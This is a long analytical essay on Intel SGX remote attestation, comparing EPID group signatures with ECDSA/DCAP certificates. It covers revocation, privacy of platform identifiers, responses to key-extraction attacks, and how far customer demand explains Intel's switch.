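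A more careful thief could avoid leaving such a trail. He could use a false quote to obtain the insurance firm's decryption key, then read the customer records in private. His signature would look like any other. If each of a million chips in a group attested once a day, his would be one extra quote among a million. Intel would have no private key to add to PrivRL and no reason to add his signature to SigRL.

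Linkable quotes would help expose an attacker only if he used the key heavily. If the same pseudonym appeared thousands of times in an hour, a developer could suspect that several machines were sharing a key. If it appeared once a day, the quotes would seem to come from one ordinary machine. An identifiable key used this sparingly would probably escape notice too, but once someone became suspicious, verifiers could find every quote it had signed.

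Brickell and Li's formal guarantee has the same limit. They prove that an attacker cannot forge a signature if the issuer has already revoked every key he holds, by listing either the key itself or one of its signatures. The proof does not cover a stolen key that is on neither list. Jeudy and Sanders call it "very unclear" how anyone would fill the private key list in practice, since only the platform knows its key. That is too pessimistic for SGX, where a thief might publish a key or a researcher might report one, but it is fair for a key that the thief keeps secret.

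### TCB recovery under EPID

The lists also worked poorly against a flaw shared by many processors. Academic researchers extracted SGX attestation keys in 2018 and again in 2020, and Intel responded both times with microcode updates and TCB recovery. Revoking only the extracted keys would not have been enough, because other people might have used the same flaws on other machines, and Intel could not know which. A flaw in a whole product line puts every unpatched machine at risk at once, whereas Brickell and Li had expected attacks on hardware not to scale.

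Under EPID, TCB recovery gave patched platforms new keys in new groups. After the owner installed the update, which raised the processor's security version, the platform repeated the join process. A key stolen before the update could not sign for the new group because its credential from the issuer was for the old group.

Intel describes the same principle for its Converged Security and Management Engine, a separate controller that also used EPID. A firmware update with a higher security version moved the controller to a different group, and software on the machine obtained the new key automatically.

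Unpatched SGX platforms stayed in their old groups, and IAS began to mark their quotes as out of date. Intel used this status for platforms it had not revoked because it had not identified them as compromised. An honest owner who hadn't yet installed the update would get this result, but so would a thief using a key stolen from an unpatched machine, unless Intel had separately revoked that key. A developer relying on this status had to accept or reject both.

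Developers had strong reasons to accept platforms that had not installed an update for a while. Because clients were anonymous and often outside the developer's control, Intel warned that enforcing an update immediately could deny service to many platforms whose owners had not had a chance to install it. Intel described grace periods as a way to reduce this disruption, but they also gave anyone with an already stolen key more time to use it.

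Many owners could not patch quickly because they had to wait for their computer's manufacturer to release a BIOS update. Intel explained that microcode loaded by the operating system did not clear the out-of-date status, because SGX needed microcode loaded earlier, from the BIOS. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a study of SGX vulnerabilities and how vendors handled them, found that manufacturers took almost two months on average to release BIOS updates for major SGX flaws. Some products had a fix before the flaw became public, while others waited several months or never got one.

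TCB recovery was a broad remedy, but unlike group revocation alone, it let honest owners attest again. It could also handle stolen keys Intel had never identified, provided developers eventually stopped accepting the old groups.

### Did SGX's lists ever contain anything?

Intel's specification, its revocation manual and Brickell and Li's papers contain no evidence that SGX's PrivRL or SigRL ever held a real entry. These documents explain how the lists work and do not record their use, so this only weakly suggests that the lists were empty.

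Intel's specification includes a sample SigRL that decodes to 80 bytes, too short for even one 128-byte entry. Intel included it only to show developers what a response might look like, so it is weak evidence about the lists in actual use.

While IAS was running, any registered developer could download the SigRL for a group and count its entries, and some may still have copies. But Intel's interface offered no way to download PrivRL, so a developer would have learned of an entry only when IAS rejected a quote because Intel had revoked the key that signed it.

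## How does ECDSA attestation name and revoke a platform?

Under ECDSA attestation, Intel issues each SGX platform certificates that contain its PPID, and a verifier can trace every quote to one of these certificates. To revoke a platform, Intel adds its certificate to a revocation list. The other platforms do no extra work, and their quotes stay the same size however long the list becomes.

### From the chip's secret to the quote

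An ECDSA signature shows only that the signer held a particular private key. In the design that Intel (2019) describes, a verifier can find out whether the key belongs to genuine SGX hardware by following a series of signatures back to Intel. The keys depend on each other as follows:

1. The chain starts with the Root Provisioning Key, the secret that each processor shares with Intel. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, part of the manual for a data-analysis product that uses enclaves, describes it as the source of the next key.
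2. An Intel-signed enclave on the platform, the provisioning certification enclave, derives the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from this secret and from the version numbers of the platform's security updates.
3. Intel works out the matching public key from its own copy of the secret and publishes it in a PCK certificate.
4. The quoting enclave creates an attestation key and puts a hash of the public half in a report about itself. The provisioning certification enclave signs this report with the PCK.
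5. The quoting enclave signs the application enclave's report with the attestation key. To complete the quote, it attaches the attestation key's public half, its own signed report and, normally, the PCK certificate.

The quoting enclave derives the attestation key from a seal key, so it can recreate the attestation key after a restart without storing it. Seal keys come from the Root Seal Key, which Intel says it does not retain, so Intel should not know the attestation key. But Intel does know the secret from which the PCK is derived, so it could in principle compute the PCK's private half and certify an attestation key of its own. With EPID, Intel said it never knew a chip's private key, but as the issuer it could already have created extra group members, so the change gives it little new power to forge quotes.

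The PCK also depends on how far the owner has patched the platform. Suppose a server is at security level 5 and an update raises it to level 6. The server can now derive a PCK for level 6, and Intel issues a separate certificate for that key. It can still derive the key for level 5, but a server that has not installed the update cannot derive the key for level 6. A quote with a level 6 certificate therefore shows that the platform has reached at least that level. One platform can have several PCK certificates, all with the same PPID.

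Servers with several processors need an extra step, because the processors share a set of root keys that did not exist when Intel made the chips. The owner sends Intel these keys in a file called a platform manifest. Intel stores the keys if the owner registers the server directly, but discards them as soon as it derives the PCK if the owner instead includes the manifest in a request for certificates. A flag in the certificate shows which method the owner used.

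### Which fields identify the platform

Intel (2020) requires every PCK certificate to contain the PPID. A standard quote also contains several other values that a verifier could use to recognise a platform:

| Value | Where it appears | What it identifies | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPID | PCK certificate | One processor or one multi-processor platform | Not security updates |
| Platform instance ID | PCK certificates for multi-processor platforms | One multi-processor platform | Not security updates |
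| PCK public key | PCK certificate | One platform at one security level | Use of a certificate for another level |
| Quoting enclave identifier | Quote header | One platform | A reset of certain firmware settings by the owner |
| Attestation public key | Signature data | One platform at one security level | A security update or the same firmware reset |
| FMSPC | PCK certificate | A processor model and platform type, shared by many machines | Not security updates |

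Intel let owners change the quoting enclave identifier so that it would not be a permanent hardware ID. But changing it gives an owner little privacy if the quote still contains a certificate with the PPID.

When a data centre requests a certificate, it can encrypt the PPID with a public key belonging to Intel's certification service. The encryption includes fresh randomness, so the same PPID produces a different result each time. Someone who intercepts two requests cannot tell from the encrypted values whether they concern the same platform.

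A quote can also contain the encrypted PPID in place of the certificate. This hides the PPID from someone who has only the quote, but they can still link quotes by the attestation key or the identifier in the header. Checking the quote requires the PCK's public key, which comes in a certificate that contains the PPID in plain text. The encrypted option therefore hides the PPID from a verifier only if the verifier has someone else check the quote. Intel's verification enclave, at least in the 2019 version, rejects quotes with an encrypted PPID because it requires the full certificate chain in the quote.

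Intel sees the PPID when it issues certificates, but it doesn't see the quotes if verifiers check them locally. Anyone who receives a standard quote sees the PPID and can store it or compare it with other people's records. In 2018, Intel described controls over enclaves' access to the PPID, but these protect it only from other software on the machine.

### How a verifier checks one quote

Suppose the insurance firm from the earlier example receives a quote from its rented server and checks it with Intel's DCAP verification library. The library needs the quote, a set of signed data that Intel publishes, and a date for deciding whether any of the data has expired. The check has six parts:

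1. Certificate chain: the library confirms that Intel's root authority certified an intermediate authority, and that the intermediate authority issued the PCK certificate. Intel has one intermediate authority for single-processor platforms and another for multi-processor ones. The library has Intel's root public key built in, so a forger cannot substitute a root of his own.
2. CRLs: the library looks for the PCK certificate on the list from the authority that issued it, and for that authority's certificate on the root's list.
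3. TCB information: for each processor model, Intel signs a file that lists security levels and their current status. The library compares these levels with the version numbers in the PCK certificate, which cover 16 components and the provisioning certification enclave.
4. Identity of the quoting enclave: the library checks the PCK's signature on the quoting enclave's report and confirms that the hash in the report matches the attestation key. It then compares the enclave's signer, product number and version with the values that Intel publishes. Without this comparison, a genuine machine could present a key from an outdated quoting enclave with a known flaw.
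5. Signature: the library uses the attestation key to check the signature on the quote's header and the application enclave's report.
6. Status: the library combines the results into a verdict on the platform.

If the signatures are valid and Intel has not revoked the platform, the verdict may be that the platform is up to date, out of date, in need of a configuration change, or both of the last two. The firm can decide whether to accept any of these four verdicts. Intel tells verifiers never to override three other verdicts: an invalid signature, a revoked key or platform, and an unspecified error in processing the quote.

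The library reports expired data separately from the verdict and does not treat it as an error. A developer who reads only the verdict could therefore accept a quote after checking it against an expired CRL. For strict compliance with its policy, Intel tells verifiers to use a trusted clock and accept a quote only if none of the data has expired and the platform has the latest patches.

The firm must still check that the enclave is running the right program, because the library confirms only that the enclave is a genuine SGX enclave. The firm can compare the enclave's measurement, which changes with each release, with an expected value, or it can accept any version from a known signer with the right product number and a recent enough security version. It must also reject an enclave in debug mode, since a debugger can read its memory.

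### How a data centre verifies without contacting Intel

Many data centres do not let their servers connect directly to the internet. They can use a caching service that stores Intel's certificates, CRLs, TCB information and enclave identities on the local network.

The operator fills the cache when it installs the servers. It runs an Intel tool on each machine to collect the encrypted PPID, the security version numbers and the quoting enclave identifier. A proxy with limited internet access sends Intel the required details and receives the machine's certificates. Because the encrypted PPID differs every time, the operator uses the quoting enclave identifier to match each machine to its certificates. According to Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation*, operators must register for an access key to request PCK certificates, but anyone can download the other data.

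When a server later produces a quote, it asks the cache for a certificate. Intel's *API Specification for PCCS* describes how the caching service selects the certificate that best matches the server's current security level. The verifier then takes the CRLs and other data from the cache, so nobody needs to contact Intel during attestation. Intel at first left data centres to write their own caching service, but it now provides one, the Provisioning Certificate Caching Service (PCCS), as part of DCAP.

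Intel signs all the cached data that a verifier relies on, so an operator cannot remove an entry from a CRL or mark an unpatched machine as up to date without invalidating the signature. But the operator can supply old data. Suppose Intel issues a CRL on 1 November that is valid for 30 days, then issues a new one on 9 November that revokes a stolen key's certificate. The first list still has a valid signature and has not expired, so a verifier whose cache still contains it could accept quotes from the stolen key for another three weeks.

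The insurance firm could avoid this problem by downloading the CRL directly from Intel instead of relying on the hosting company's cache. Each CRL has a number, so the firm could also require a minimum one. If it knows that the list of 9 November was number 58, it can refuse any check that used number 57. Intel suggests this method for verifiers without a trustworthy clock.

### Revoking one platform or marking down a whole class

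If Intel learns that one platform's PCK has leaked, it can add that key's certificate to the CRL. Quotes that depend on the certificate then fail verification, while quotes from other machines of the same model still pass. If an attacker can derive the platform's keys for several security levels, Intel has to list several certificates. Intel's certification service can also refuse to issue new certificates for a revoked processor.

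Searching for a certificate on a list takes far less computation than the proofs EPID required for each revoked signature, and the verifier does it without the platform's help. Verifiers can therefore also recheck old quotes, which a SigRL did not allow. For example, a developer who stored an ECDSA quote and its PCK certificate in January can look up the certificate on a CRL from March. A match does not prove that the January quote was false, because the key may have been stolen later, but it identifies which records to investigate.

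Intel handles a flaw that affects a whole class of processors through TCB recovery instead. It adds a new security level to the TCB information and marks previously up-to-date levels as out of date. It publishes these changes with a security advisory and, where necessary, new PCK certificates. An owner who installs the update can then use a certificate for the new level. For a multi-processor server, the owner must also send Intel an updated manifest, or Intel's service will report that the new certificate is not available.

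A verifier that wants to give owners more time can check whether an out-of-date machine is protected against a particular flaw. The verification library returns a date for the machine's security level, which the verifier compares with the publication date of Intel's advisory. If the advisory came out on 10 June, a date of 10 June or later means the machine has the patches for that advisory and all earlier ones, but an earlier date gives no such assurance.

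The PPID lets verifiers make exceptions that were impossible with unlinkable EPID quotes. During a grace period, a company could accept out-of-date quotes from the 40 servers on its list and reject those from unknown machines. This would keep out an attacker who stole a key from somebody else's unpatched machine, but not one who stole a key from a server on the list.

In April 2026, Intel planned a class-wide response for Gemini Lake, a family of low-cost processors. A researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted a key used to decrypt the SGX keys of individual Gemini Lake devices. Intel (2026) said the activity relied on flaws it had already mitigated, and that it would update its attestation service to refer to a security advisory for the potentially affected platforms. It did not mention revoking individual certificates. A CRL entry for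 the researcher's own machine would do little if the same key worked on other machines in the family.

### What revocation still costs

Identifiable certificates moved the work of revocation from the chips to verifiers, who must obtain and process the latest lists. A verifier can run the check inside SGX using Intel's quote verification enclave, but the certificate revocation list has to fit into the enclave's limited memory along with the other data. In the DCAP 1.24 release notes of 19 December 2025, Intel (2025) says it increased the size of this enclave "to support long Certificate Revocation List".

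Intel doesn't say how long the list was, or whether it was already too long for some verifiers. The change came about six weeks after Intel revoked a key that researchers had extracted, but the timing doesn't show that the revocation caused it. A few research machines would add only a few entries, even with one certificate for each security level. Intel may have revoked many more certificates for other reasons, or been preparing for larger numbers. In either case, the note shows that Intel had to allow for long lists under ECDSA too.

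A long CRL is still much easier to handle than a long SigRL. If a CRL has 1,000 entries, the verifier has a longer file to download and search, but it can reuse that file for many quotes and has no extra signatures to check. Entries can stay on the list for years, however, because Intel's PCK certificates last about seven years and a revoked certificate generally has to remain listed until it expires.

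Verifiers also have to keep the rest of their data current. CRLs, TCB information and enclave identities each have a date by which Intel expects to issue the next version. A verifier that doesn't update them may reject valid quotes because its data has expired or, if it ignores the expiry dates, accept ones it should reject. IAS used to manage this data for everyone, but with DCAP each organisation that checks its own quotes has to do so.

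### The keys extracted in 2025

In 2025, two academic teams published attacks that could expose SGX attestation keys to someone with physical access to a server. WireTap came from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM came from a team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Both attacks were on 3rd-generation Xeon processors. The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers later extended their work to newer Xeon processors with TEE.fail, for which they built the bot that signed false quotes.

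Intel responded to the first two attacks by saying that SGX's memory encryption on these servers was not designed to withstand attackers with this kind of access. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. For attacks like Battering RAM, Intel recommended an additional protection available on some newer processors. It also suggested that owners use their platform certificates to show verifiers which machines they control, and therefore how well those machines are physically protected. *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel's announcement of 28 October, said the new attack did not change the company's position.

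Intel nevertheless acted against the bot. It asked verifiers to make sure their copy of the PCK list dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, and said the bot's quotes should then fail. Intel did not say how many certificates it revoked, but it must have revoked at least one for the updated list to have this effect. All the addresses it gave were for the list that covers multi-processor platforms, which suggests that the bot's key came from a multi-processor server.

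Identifiable certificates let Intel respond this way without affecting the owners of other servers. They did not help Intel discover the theft, because the researchers reported the attack themselves and published the bot. Intel's notice asked anyone who suspected misuse of a genuine attestation key to report it, but a criminal using a stolen key privately would have no reason to do so. Until someone discovers the theft, the criminal's quotes contain a valid certificate and the PPID of a real machine.

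A PPID makes suspicious activity easier to notice. A data centre can reject quotes from machines it does not own, and two verifiers can check whether the same platform appeared in two places at once. These checks do not catch a thief who extracts a key from a machine already on the operator's list and uses it sparingly, because the operator would see a familiar PPID and a platform with the latest patches.

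Elod raised a related problem on Intel's forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*. TDX is Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines, and it uses the same PCK certificates as SGX. Elod worried that someone could extract the PCK from a processor, sell the processor second-hand and use the key months or years later. The buyer could lock the server in a secure room without knowing that a copy of its key existed. Elod asked how an owner could restore trust in such a platform and whether this required a full TCB recovery. Nobody had replied by 29 November 2025.

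A security update that moves the platform to a new level would give it a new PCK, and a thief who had copied only the old PCK could not derive the new one. But the old key would still work until Intel revoked its certificate or verifiers stopped accepting the old level. A thief who had obtained the root secret could derive the new PCK too.

### EPID and ECDSA attestation compared

The table compares EPID as SGX used it, with IAS checking the quotes, and ECDSA attestation with DCAP, where verifiers use a local cache.

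| | EPID with IAS | ECDSA with DCAP |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns about the signer | Its group and security version, plus a pseudonym if the quotes are linkable | Its PPID, processor model and security level; different verifiers can compare their records |
| Work to revoke one platform | Intel adds a key to PrivRL or a signature to SigRL; each SigRL entry adds work for every honest chip in the group | Intel adds one or more certificates to a CRL; verifiers download and search the list, and honest chips do nothing |
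| Work to deal with a flaw in a whole class | Patched chips join new groups, and IAS marks the others as out of date | Patched platforms use new certificates; Intel updates the TCB information, and verifiers have to fetch it |
| Dependence on Intel at run time | IAS checks every quote | Verifiers do not contact Intel for each quote, but they need regular updates from it |
| Detection of misuse | Heavy use of one key may show up if quotes are linkable; a stolen key used sparingly looks like any other member's | Verifiers can spot unknown machines or a PPID in two places; a stolen key used sparingly under a familiar PPID looks legitimate |

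## How much did customers and the work of verification drive the change?

Intel has explained ECDSA attestation mainly by what its data-centre customers wanted. The evidence supports part of this explanation, because many customers had good reasons to check quotes themselves instead of sending them to IAS. There is much less evidence that they wanted quotes to identify the platform, and Intel could have let them check quotes without giving up anonymity.

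### Intel's explanations from 2018 to 2026

In its December 2018 article, Intel reported "consistent feedback" that large enterprises and service providers wanted to build their own attestation capabilities, but did not name them or say how many there were. It reported no complaints about anonymous signatures and mentioned EPID only as a way to protect users' privacy. Intel came closest to reporting a demand for identity when it described Flexible Launch Control, which let a platform's owner decide which enclaves could obtain the PPID. The owner of a data centre platform is usually the operator, so this gave operators control over the identifier.

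Intel's engineers had already linked local verification to ordinary signatures. *Supporting Third Party Attestation for Intel® SGX*, by Scarlata, Johnson and colleagues, described how others could build their own attestation infrastructure with classical public-key algorithms such as ECDSA or RSA. Signatures made with either algorithm can be traced to a particular platform unless many platforms share a key.

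Intel was more specific in an orientation guide from the time when DCAP supported only Xeon E servers. Intel listed four grounds on which an organisation might want its own attestation infrastructure:

1. Large parts of its network cannot reach internet services at run time.
2. It is reluctant to leave decisions about trust to third parties.
3. Its applications run across many machines, as in a peer-to-peer network, and would benefit from not relying on a single point of verification.
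4. It has requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy properties.

Intel repeated these grounds in a later edition of the guide.

Intel gave a shorter explanation after it dropped EPID from its new server chips. A developer named Kris found that EPID attestation failed on a rented cloud server with a 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processor, and asked on Intel's forum why the company had removed it. Ken, answering for Intel, said that data-centre customers had moved towards ECDSA because it gave them more control and made them less reliant on Intel's infrastructure. He would not comment on EPID's future. The exact date of his reply is unclear, but Intel used almost the same words in the support article it last reviewed on 28 October 2022. Both describe the 3rd-generation chips as Intel's newest, so they probably date from around the same time.

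By April 2024, Intel had reworded the fourth ground as "Prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted" and added a fifth, the larger enclaves available on Xeon Scalable processors. Intel still listed all five in May 2026, more than a year after it closed IAS. Customers who needed larger enclaves had to use ECDSA because Intel had left EPID out of those chips, so the fifth ground is not an argument against EPID itself.

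### Who checks a quote, and what it reveals

Intel changed two things at once. With IAS, Intel checked each quote, and the quote hid the platform. With DCAP, verifiers check quotes themselves, and each quote identifies the platform. These are separate choices, and Intel has offered every combination of them for one product or another:

| | Quote or signature hides the platform | Quote identifies the platform |
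|---|---|---|
| Intel checks it | SGX with EPID and IAS | SGX with ECDSA and Trust Authority |
| The verifier checks it | Other EPID devices, with Intel's software kit | SGX with ECDSA and DCAP |

Intel never gave SGX customers a way to check anonymous quotes themselves, although EPID allows it. For other EPID devices, Intel explained that the issuer provides verifiers with the group public keys and revocation lists. Intel also offered its software kit as open source and encouraged manufacturers of connected devices to adopt EPID as an industry standard.

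To offer the same for SGX, Intel would have had to make four changes:

- publish the public key of each SGX group;
- sign and publish all three revocation lists;
- publish which groups were up to date, since the groups followed the TCB version;
- release a quoting enclave that did not encrypt the signature for IAS alone.

None of this requires identifying a platform. Intel already gave the SigRL to registered developers, and it now publishes the equivalent information for ECDSA.

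A developer called Yi asked on Intel's forum whether a company could run its own server for checking SGX quotes and manage its own revocation list. Intel replied that only IAS could generate the SigRL, and recommended its recently released DCAP to customers who wanted to run their own service. This explains why Yi could not take over Intel's role as issuer, but not why Yi could not check quotes. A verifier can check a signature against a revocation list without generating the list, and under DCAP, too, Intel generates the lists and others use copies.

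OPERA, the 2019 prototype that kept EPID signatures, showed that local checking worked with unmodified SGX chips. Chen and colleagues could not obtain the keys of Intel's groups, so they set up their own. An issuing enclave on a public server created an EPID group, and a second enclave on each platform joined it and signed quotes for the other enclaves there. Anyone with the group's certificate could check those quotes without contacting Intel. OPERA still needed IAS to confirm periodically that its own enclaves were genuine and up to date. Each confirmation took about 0.4 seconds on the platform, so even an hourly check used only about 0.01% of the time. Intel would not have needed the extra groups, because it held the keys to the original ones.

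If Intel had published PrivRL to allow local EPID verification, any verifier could have used a listed key to pick out the old quotes that the revoked platform had signed. With IAS, only Intel could do this, because only Intel could decrypt the signatures. Still, only platforms whose keys had leaked would have lost privacy, whereas every standard ECDSA quote identifies the platform it came from.

Data centres would also have had more work after a security update, because each patched machine would have needed to exchange messages with Intel to join a new group. A proxy could have relayed these messages, since machines joined a group only at setup and after such updates. Ordinary certificates would still have been simpler for an operator with thousands of servers, and this may have influenced Intel's choice, though it is not among the four grounds.

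### Networks without internet access

Intel's first reason is the easiest to believe, because it concerns how data centres build their networks. Many keep their servers off the internet, and Intel adds that they do not rely on outside services at run time. IAS did not fit such a network, because the verifier had to contact Intel for every quote.

DCAP solved this with a local cache. The cache could also have held EPID group keys and revocation lists, with the same risk of outdated data. The platforms would also have needed a recent SigRL, which an operator could have supplied from the same cache. A ban on internet access therefore rules out IAS, but not anonymous signatures.

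### Keeping decisions about trust in-house

An organisation that checks its own quotes can decide what to accept without relying on Intel to judge each quote, and it does not have to tell Intel which enclave it is attesting. It still relies on Intel for revocation data, as Chen and colleagues point out.

The benefit can disappear if the hosting company runs the verification service. Suppose the insurance firm asks its hosting company whether a quote is valid. The company could run the program on a machine without SGX, read the customer records and still report that the check had succeeded. Chen and colleagues warn of this collusion and note that a data centre's operator will typically run its attestation service too. A customer who wants protection from the operator must therefore check the quote independently.

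To check an ECDSA quote themselves, customers have to see the platform's certificate, which contains the PPID. The hosting company can therefore protect the identity of its servers only if customers let someone else check their quotes. With locally verified EPID, customers could have checked quotes themselves without learning which server had produced them. Wanting to keep trust decisions in-house is a good reason to want local verification, but for customers of a cloud provider, anonymous quotes would meet that need at least as well as identifiable ones.

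### Single points of verification and delay

Every SGX application that used EPID depended on IAS being available and fast enough. If IAS failed or could not handle the number of requests, all of these applications would have had to wait. Chen and colleagues give two examples of applications for which this was a problem. Users of cloud providers may want to attest each of the small functions they run, which start and stop frequently. In some blockchains, thousands of machines run contracts inside enclaves and need to check each other's work.

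Chen and colleagues measured how much time IAS added to attestation, using one Dell laptop connected to the internet over Wi-Fi and empty revocation lists. Averaged over 10,000 runs, sending a quote to IAS and receiving the report took 195.25 milliseconds, while checking a basic EPID signature on the laptop took 13.77 milliseconds. The next table compares attestation through IAS and through OPERA, where checking a quote also meant checking a short chain of certificates.

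| Step | With IAS | With OPERA |
|---|---|---|
| Platform produces the quote | 8.46 ms | 5.17 ms |
| Quote is checked | 195.25 ms, including the round trip | 13.81 ms, locally |
| Total | 203.71 ms | 18.98 ms |

Most of the delay therefore came from using a remote service, not from checking the group signature. If IAS also took 13.77 milliseconds to check the signature, the check made up only about 7% of the round trip. The rest was network time and IAS's other processing of the request, which Chen and colleagues did not time separately.

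A server with a wired connection might have reached IAS faster than a laptop on Wi-Fi. But even if the round trip had taken half as long, local verification would still have been about seven times as fast. Entries on the revocation lists would have added work to both methods, because IAS had to make the same checks as a local verifier. They would also have slowed the platform, which had to produce a proof for each SigRL entry.

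Chen and colleagues did not time ECDSA attestation, so their results don't establish how much faster an ordinary signature would have been. With empty revocation lists, however, a local verifier on that laptop took less than 14 milliseconds to check an EPID signature. Switching to ECDSA could not have saved the verifier more than that. By comparison, moving verification from IAS to the laptop saved about 181 milliseconds.

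In *Formal Foundations for Intel SGX Data Center Attestation Primitives*, Sardar, Faqeh and Fetzer write that DCAP addresses availability concerns and performs better than EPID attestation. This is a fair comparison of the two systems Intel offered, but the systems differ in who checks the quote as well as in the type of signature. Judging by the OPERA figures, most of the speed improvement would have come from checking quotes locally.

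The time saved matters only to some applications. A cloud function that runs for one second and attests when it starts would spend about a fifth of a second on attestation through IAS, while a database that attests once a day would hardly be affected. Intel's own example is peer-to-peer networks, which can include private individuals' computers as well as data-centre servers. Such a network has good reason to avoid a central verifier, but its members may not want to give every other member a permanent identifier for their computers.

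### Where anonymity was itself the problem

Only the fourth ground is an argument for identifiable quotes. Intel gave no example of an environment whose requirements conflicted with EPID's privacy. It later referred to anonymity that "is not permitted", which suggests a rule, but it does not say whether that rule is a law, a contract or a company's own policy.

A cloud operator's inventory is the most obvious case. Suppose the hosting company has promised the insurance firm that its program will run only on 40 servers in a locked building. An EPID quote shows that the program is running on a genuine SGX platform with a certain security version, but not whether that platform is in the locked building or on the desk of an employee with the tools to attack it. With ECDSA, the company can give the firm a list of the 40 servers' PPIDs, and the firm can reject quotes from any other machine. Intel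 recommended a similar use of platform certificates in 2025, after researchers extracted keys through physical attacks, but its early guide does not mention this threat.

EPID could have met part of this need. With linkable quotes, the company could have had each server sign once under the company's own basename at installation, stored the 40 resulting pseudonyms, and then accepted only quotes that matched one of them. Outsiders with other basenames could not have used those pseudonyms to track the servers.

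This method has two weaknesses. A server that joined a new group after a security update would have had a new pseudonym, so the company would have had to record all 40 again. The insurance firm could not have used the company's list in its own checks, because its service ID would have given it a different basename and therefore different pseudonyms. The method would have suited an operator that wanted to recognise its own machines, but several organisations that wanted to refer to the same machine in a contract or an audit would have needed an identifier that was the same for all of them, which EPID was designed not to provide.

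The fourth ground is a real reason to offer identifiable attestation, but it applies only to some customers. Even in Intel's later wording, it covers only places where anonymity is not permitted. On its own, it supports adding ECDSA as an option but not removing EPID.

It is difficult to tell how many customers cared about it. *AGAPECert* (Palacios, Ault and colleagues, 2022) presents the first three grounds as limitations of EPID, leaves out the fourth, and treats EPID's anonymity as a feature. It describes a system that lets a company run regulator-approved code on its private data, for example to certify where a fishing boat made its catch, without handing over the data. The paper's wording follows Intel's closely, so it is not an independent source for the first three grounds, but it does show that a developer could want local verification without objecting to anonymity.

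### Developers for whom IAS was easier

Some developers would have preferred to keep the old arrangement. Kris considered ECDSA attestation "significantly more complex to develop" and had hoped to save time by using EPID. Armin, who accepted that the change would mean losing some privacy, asked whether IAS could check quotes from a processor that supported only ECDSA. Intel's support staff answered that it could not, and that the service provider had to build its own attestation service. Yi also noted the loss of anonymity, and worried that a local service might miss a revocation and keep trusting vulnerable processors. Yi wrongly believed that DCAP had no revocation lists, but was right about the risk of outdated data.

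Three forum posts cannot show what most developers thought, and satisfied users have less reason to post. But Intel confirmed the practical complaint, acknowledging that DCAP requires providers to manage more infrastructure than EPID attestation did. It also said that one purpose of IAS was to simplify handling platforms with different security versions. Developers who moved to DCAP had to take over that work.

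The extra work came mainly from the loss of a service that checked quotes for developers, not from ECDSA signatures, which are simpler than EPID's. Verifying EPID quotes locally would have caused much the same trouble. In 2023 Intel launched a hosted service for verifying ECDSA quotes, which suggests that many customers were still willing to leave verification to someone else. Those who wanted to keep it in-house may have been the largest customers.

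### How far to trust Intel's account

All the direct evidence about what customers asked for comes from Intel, which had an interest in presenting its decisions as a response to demand. Its 2018 statement deserves more weight than the later ones because Intel was then adding an option and had no removal to justify. Intel also reported that important customers wanted to depend on it less, which a vendor has little obvious reason to invent. Chen and colleagues' 2019 complaints about IAS also suggest such demand, although they argued from the needs of particular applications and did not survey customers.

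The explanation Intel gave around 2022 is weaker. Customers may well have moved towards ECDSA, but anyone who wanted to check SGX quotes without IAS had no other supported choice. Their move shows that they wanted what DCAP offered as a whole, but not that they preferred identifiable signatures to anonymous ones, because Intel never let them choose between the two on equal terms.

The demand for control also doesn't explain why Intel removed EPID from its new server chips. A customer who wanted to run its own service could do so as soon as DCAP was available, whether or not the chip could also produce EPID quotes. The two methods could coexist, as they did on the Xeon E-2200 and E-2300 series. Those servers would also provide the best test of Intel's claim that customers had moved to DCAP, since their owners could choose between it and IAS. Intel received every request to IAS and issued every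 PCK certificate, so it could have estimated how many customers used each method, but it cited no such figures when it made the claim.

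## How much did revocation and other causes drive the change?

Demand from data centres explains why Intel offered ECDSA attestation, but not why it left EPID out of new server chips or closed IAS. The difficulty of revocation under EPID is a plausible cause, but all the evidence for it is circumstantial. Intel's withdrawal of SGX from ordinary PCs better explains the closure of IAS.

### The case for revocation

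Every entry on a SigRL slowed attestation for every honest chip in the group, and this mattered more as SGX moved from PCs to data centres. At Brickell and Li's upper figure of 10 milliseconds per entry, a list of 100 entries adds a second to each attestation. A user whose PC attests once at sign-in to a streaming service would hardly notice, but a cloud function that runs for one second and attests at startup would take twice as long.

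The chips also needed the current SigRL before they signed, so a data centre without internet access would have had to bring in each new list and pass it to all its servers.

Brickell and Li had expected revocation to be rare, but the flaws that exposed SGX keys in 2018 and 2020 affected many machines at once. If an attacker had secretly used the same flaws, EPID signatures would not have shown which machines' keys the attacker had.

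The argument is strongest for servers with several processors. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains how Intel extended SGX to them. Earlier SGX processors kept a tree of check values to detect whether someone had altered memory or put back an old copy. Consulting the tree slowed programs down and storing it took up memory, so Intel left it out of the new design, which still blocks attacks by software but relies on encryption alone against physical attacks. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this encryption protects against an attacker who sees the encrypted data once, but not against one who watches it change.

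An attacker with physical access therefore had a better chance of stealing a key from these servers, and a security update might not have prevented the theft. The physical attacks of 2025 exposed keys on the same generation of processors. A manufacturer most needs to revoke individual machines when keys can be stolen this way, and Intel dropped EPID from these servers. But the link between this risk and Intel's decision is an inference, because Johnson and colleagues do not discuss revocation.

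### What Intel has said about revocation

Intel did not mention revocation as a reason when it introduced DCAP in 2018, listed the reasons for using ECDSA in its orientation guide, explained EPID's absence from new server chips, or closed IAS. It said the server chips lacked EPID "primarily" because of customers' move to ECDSA. That wording leaves room for other causes, but Intel named none.

Two of Intel's statements come close to naming revocation as a cause. Intel recommended linkable EPID quotes as the better protection against compromise, which implies that full anonymity made stolen keys harder to deal with. It also said that some environments had requirements that conflicted with EPID's privacy. Those could include a customer's need to trace a compromised machine, though Intel did not say so.

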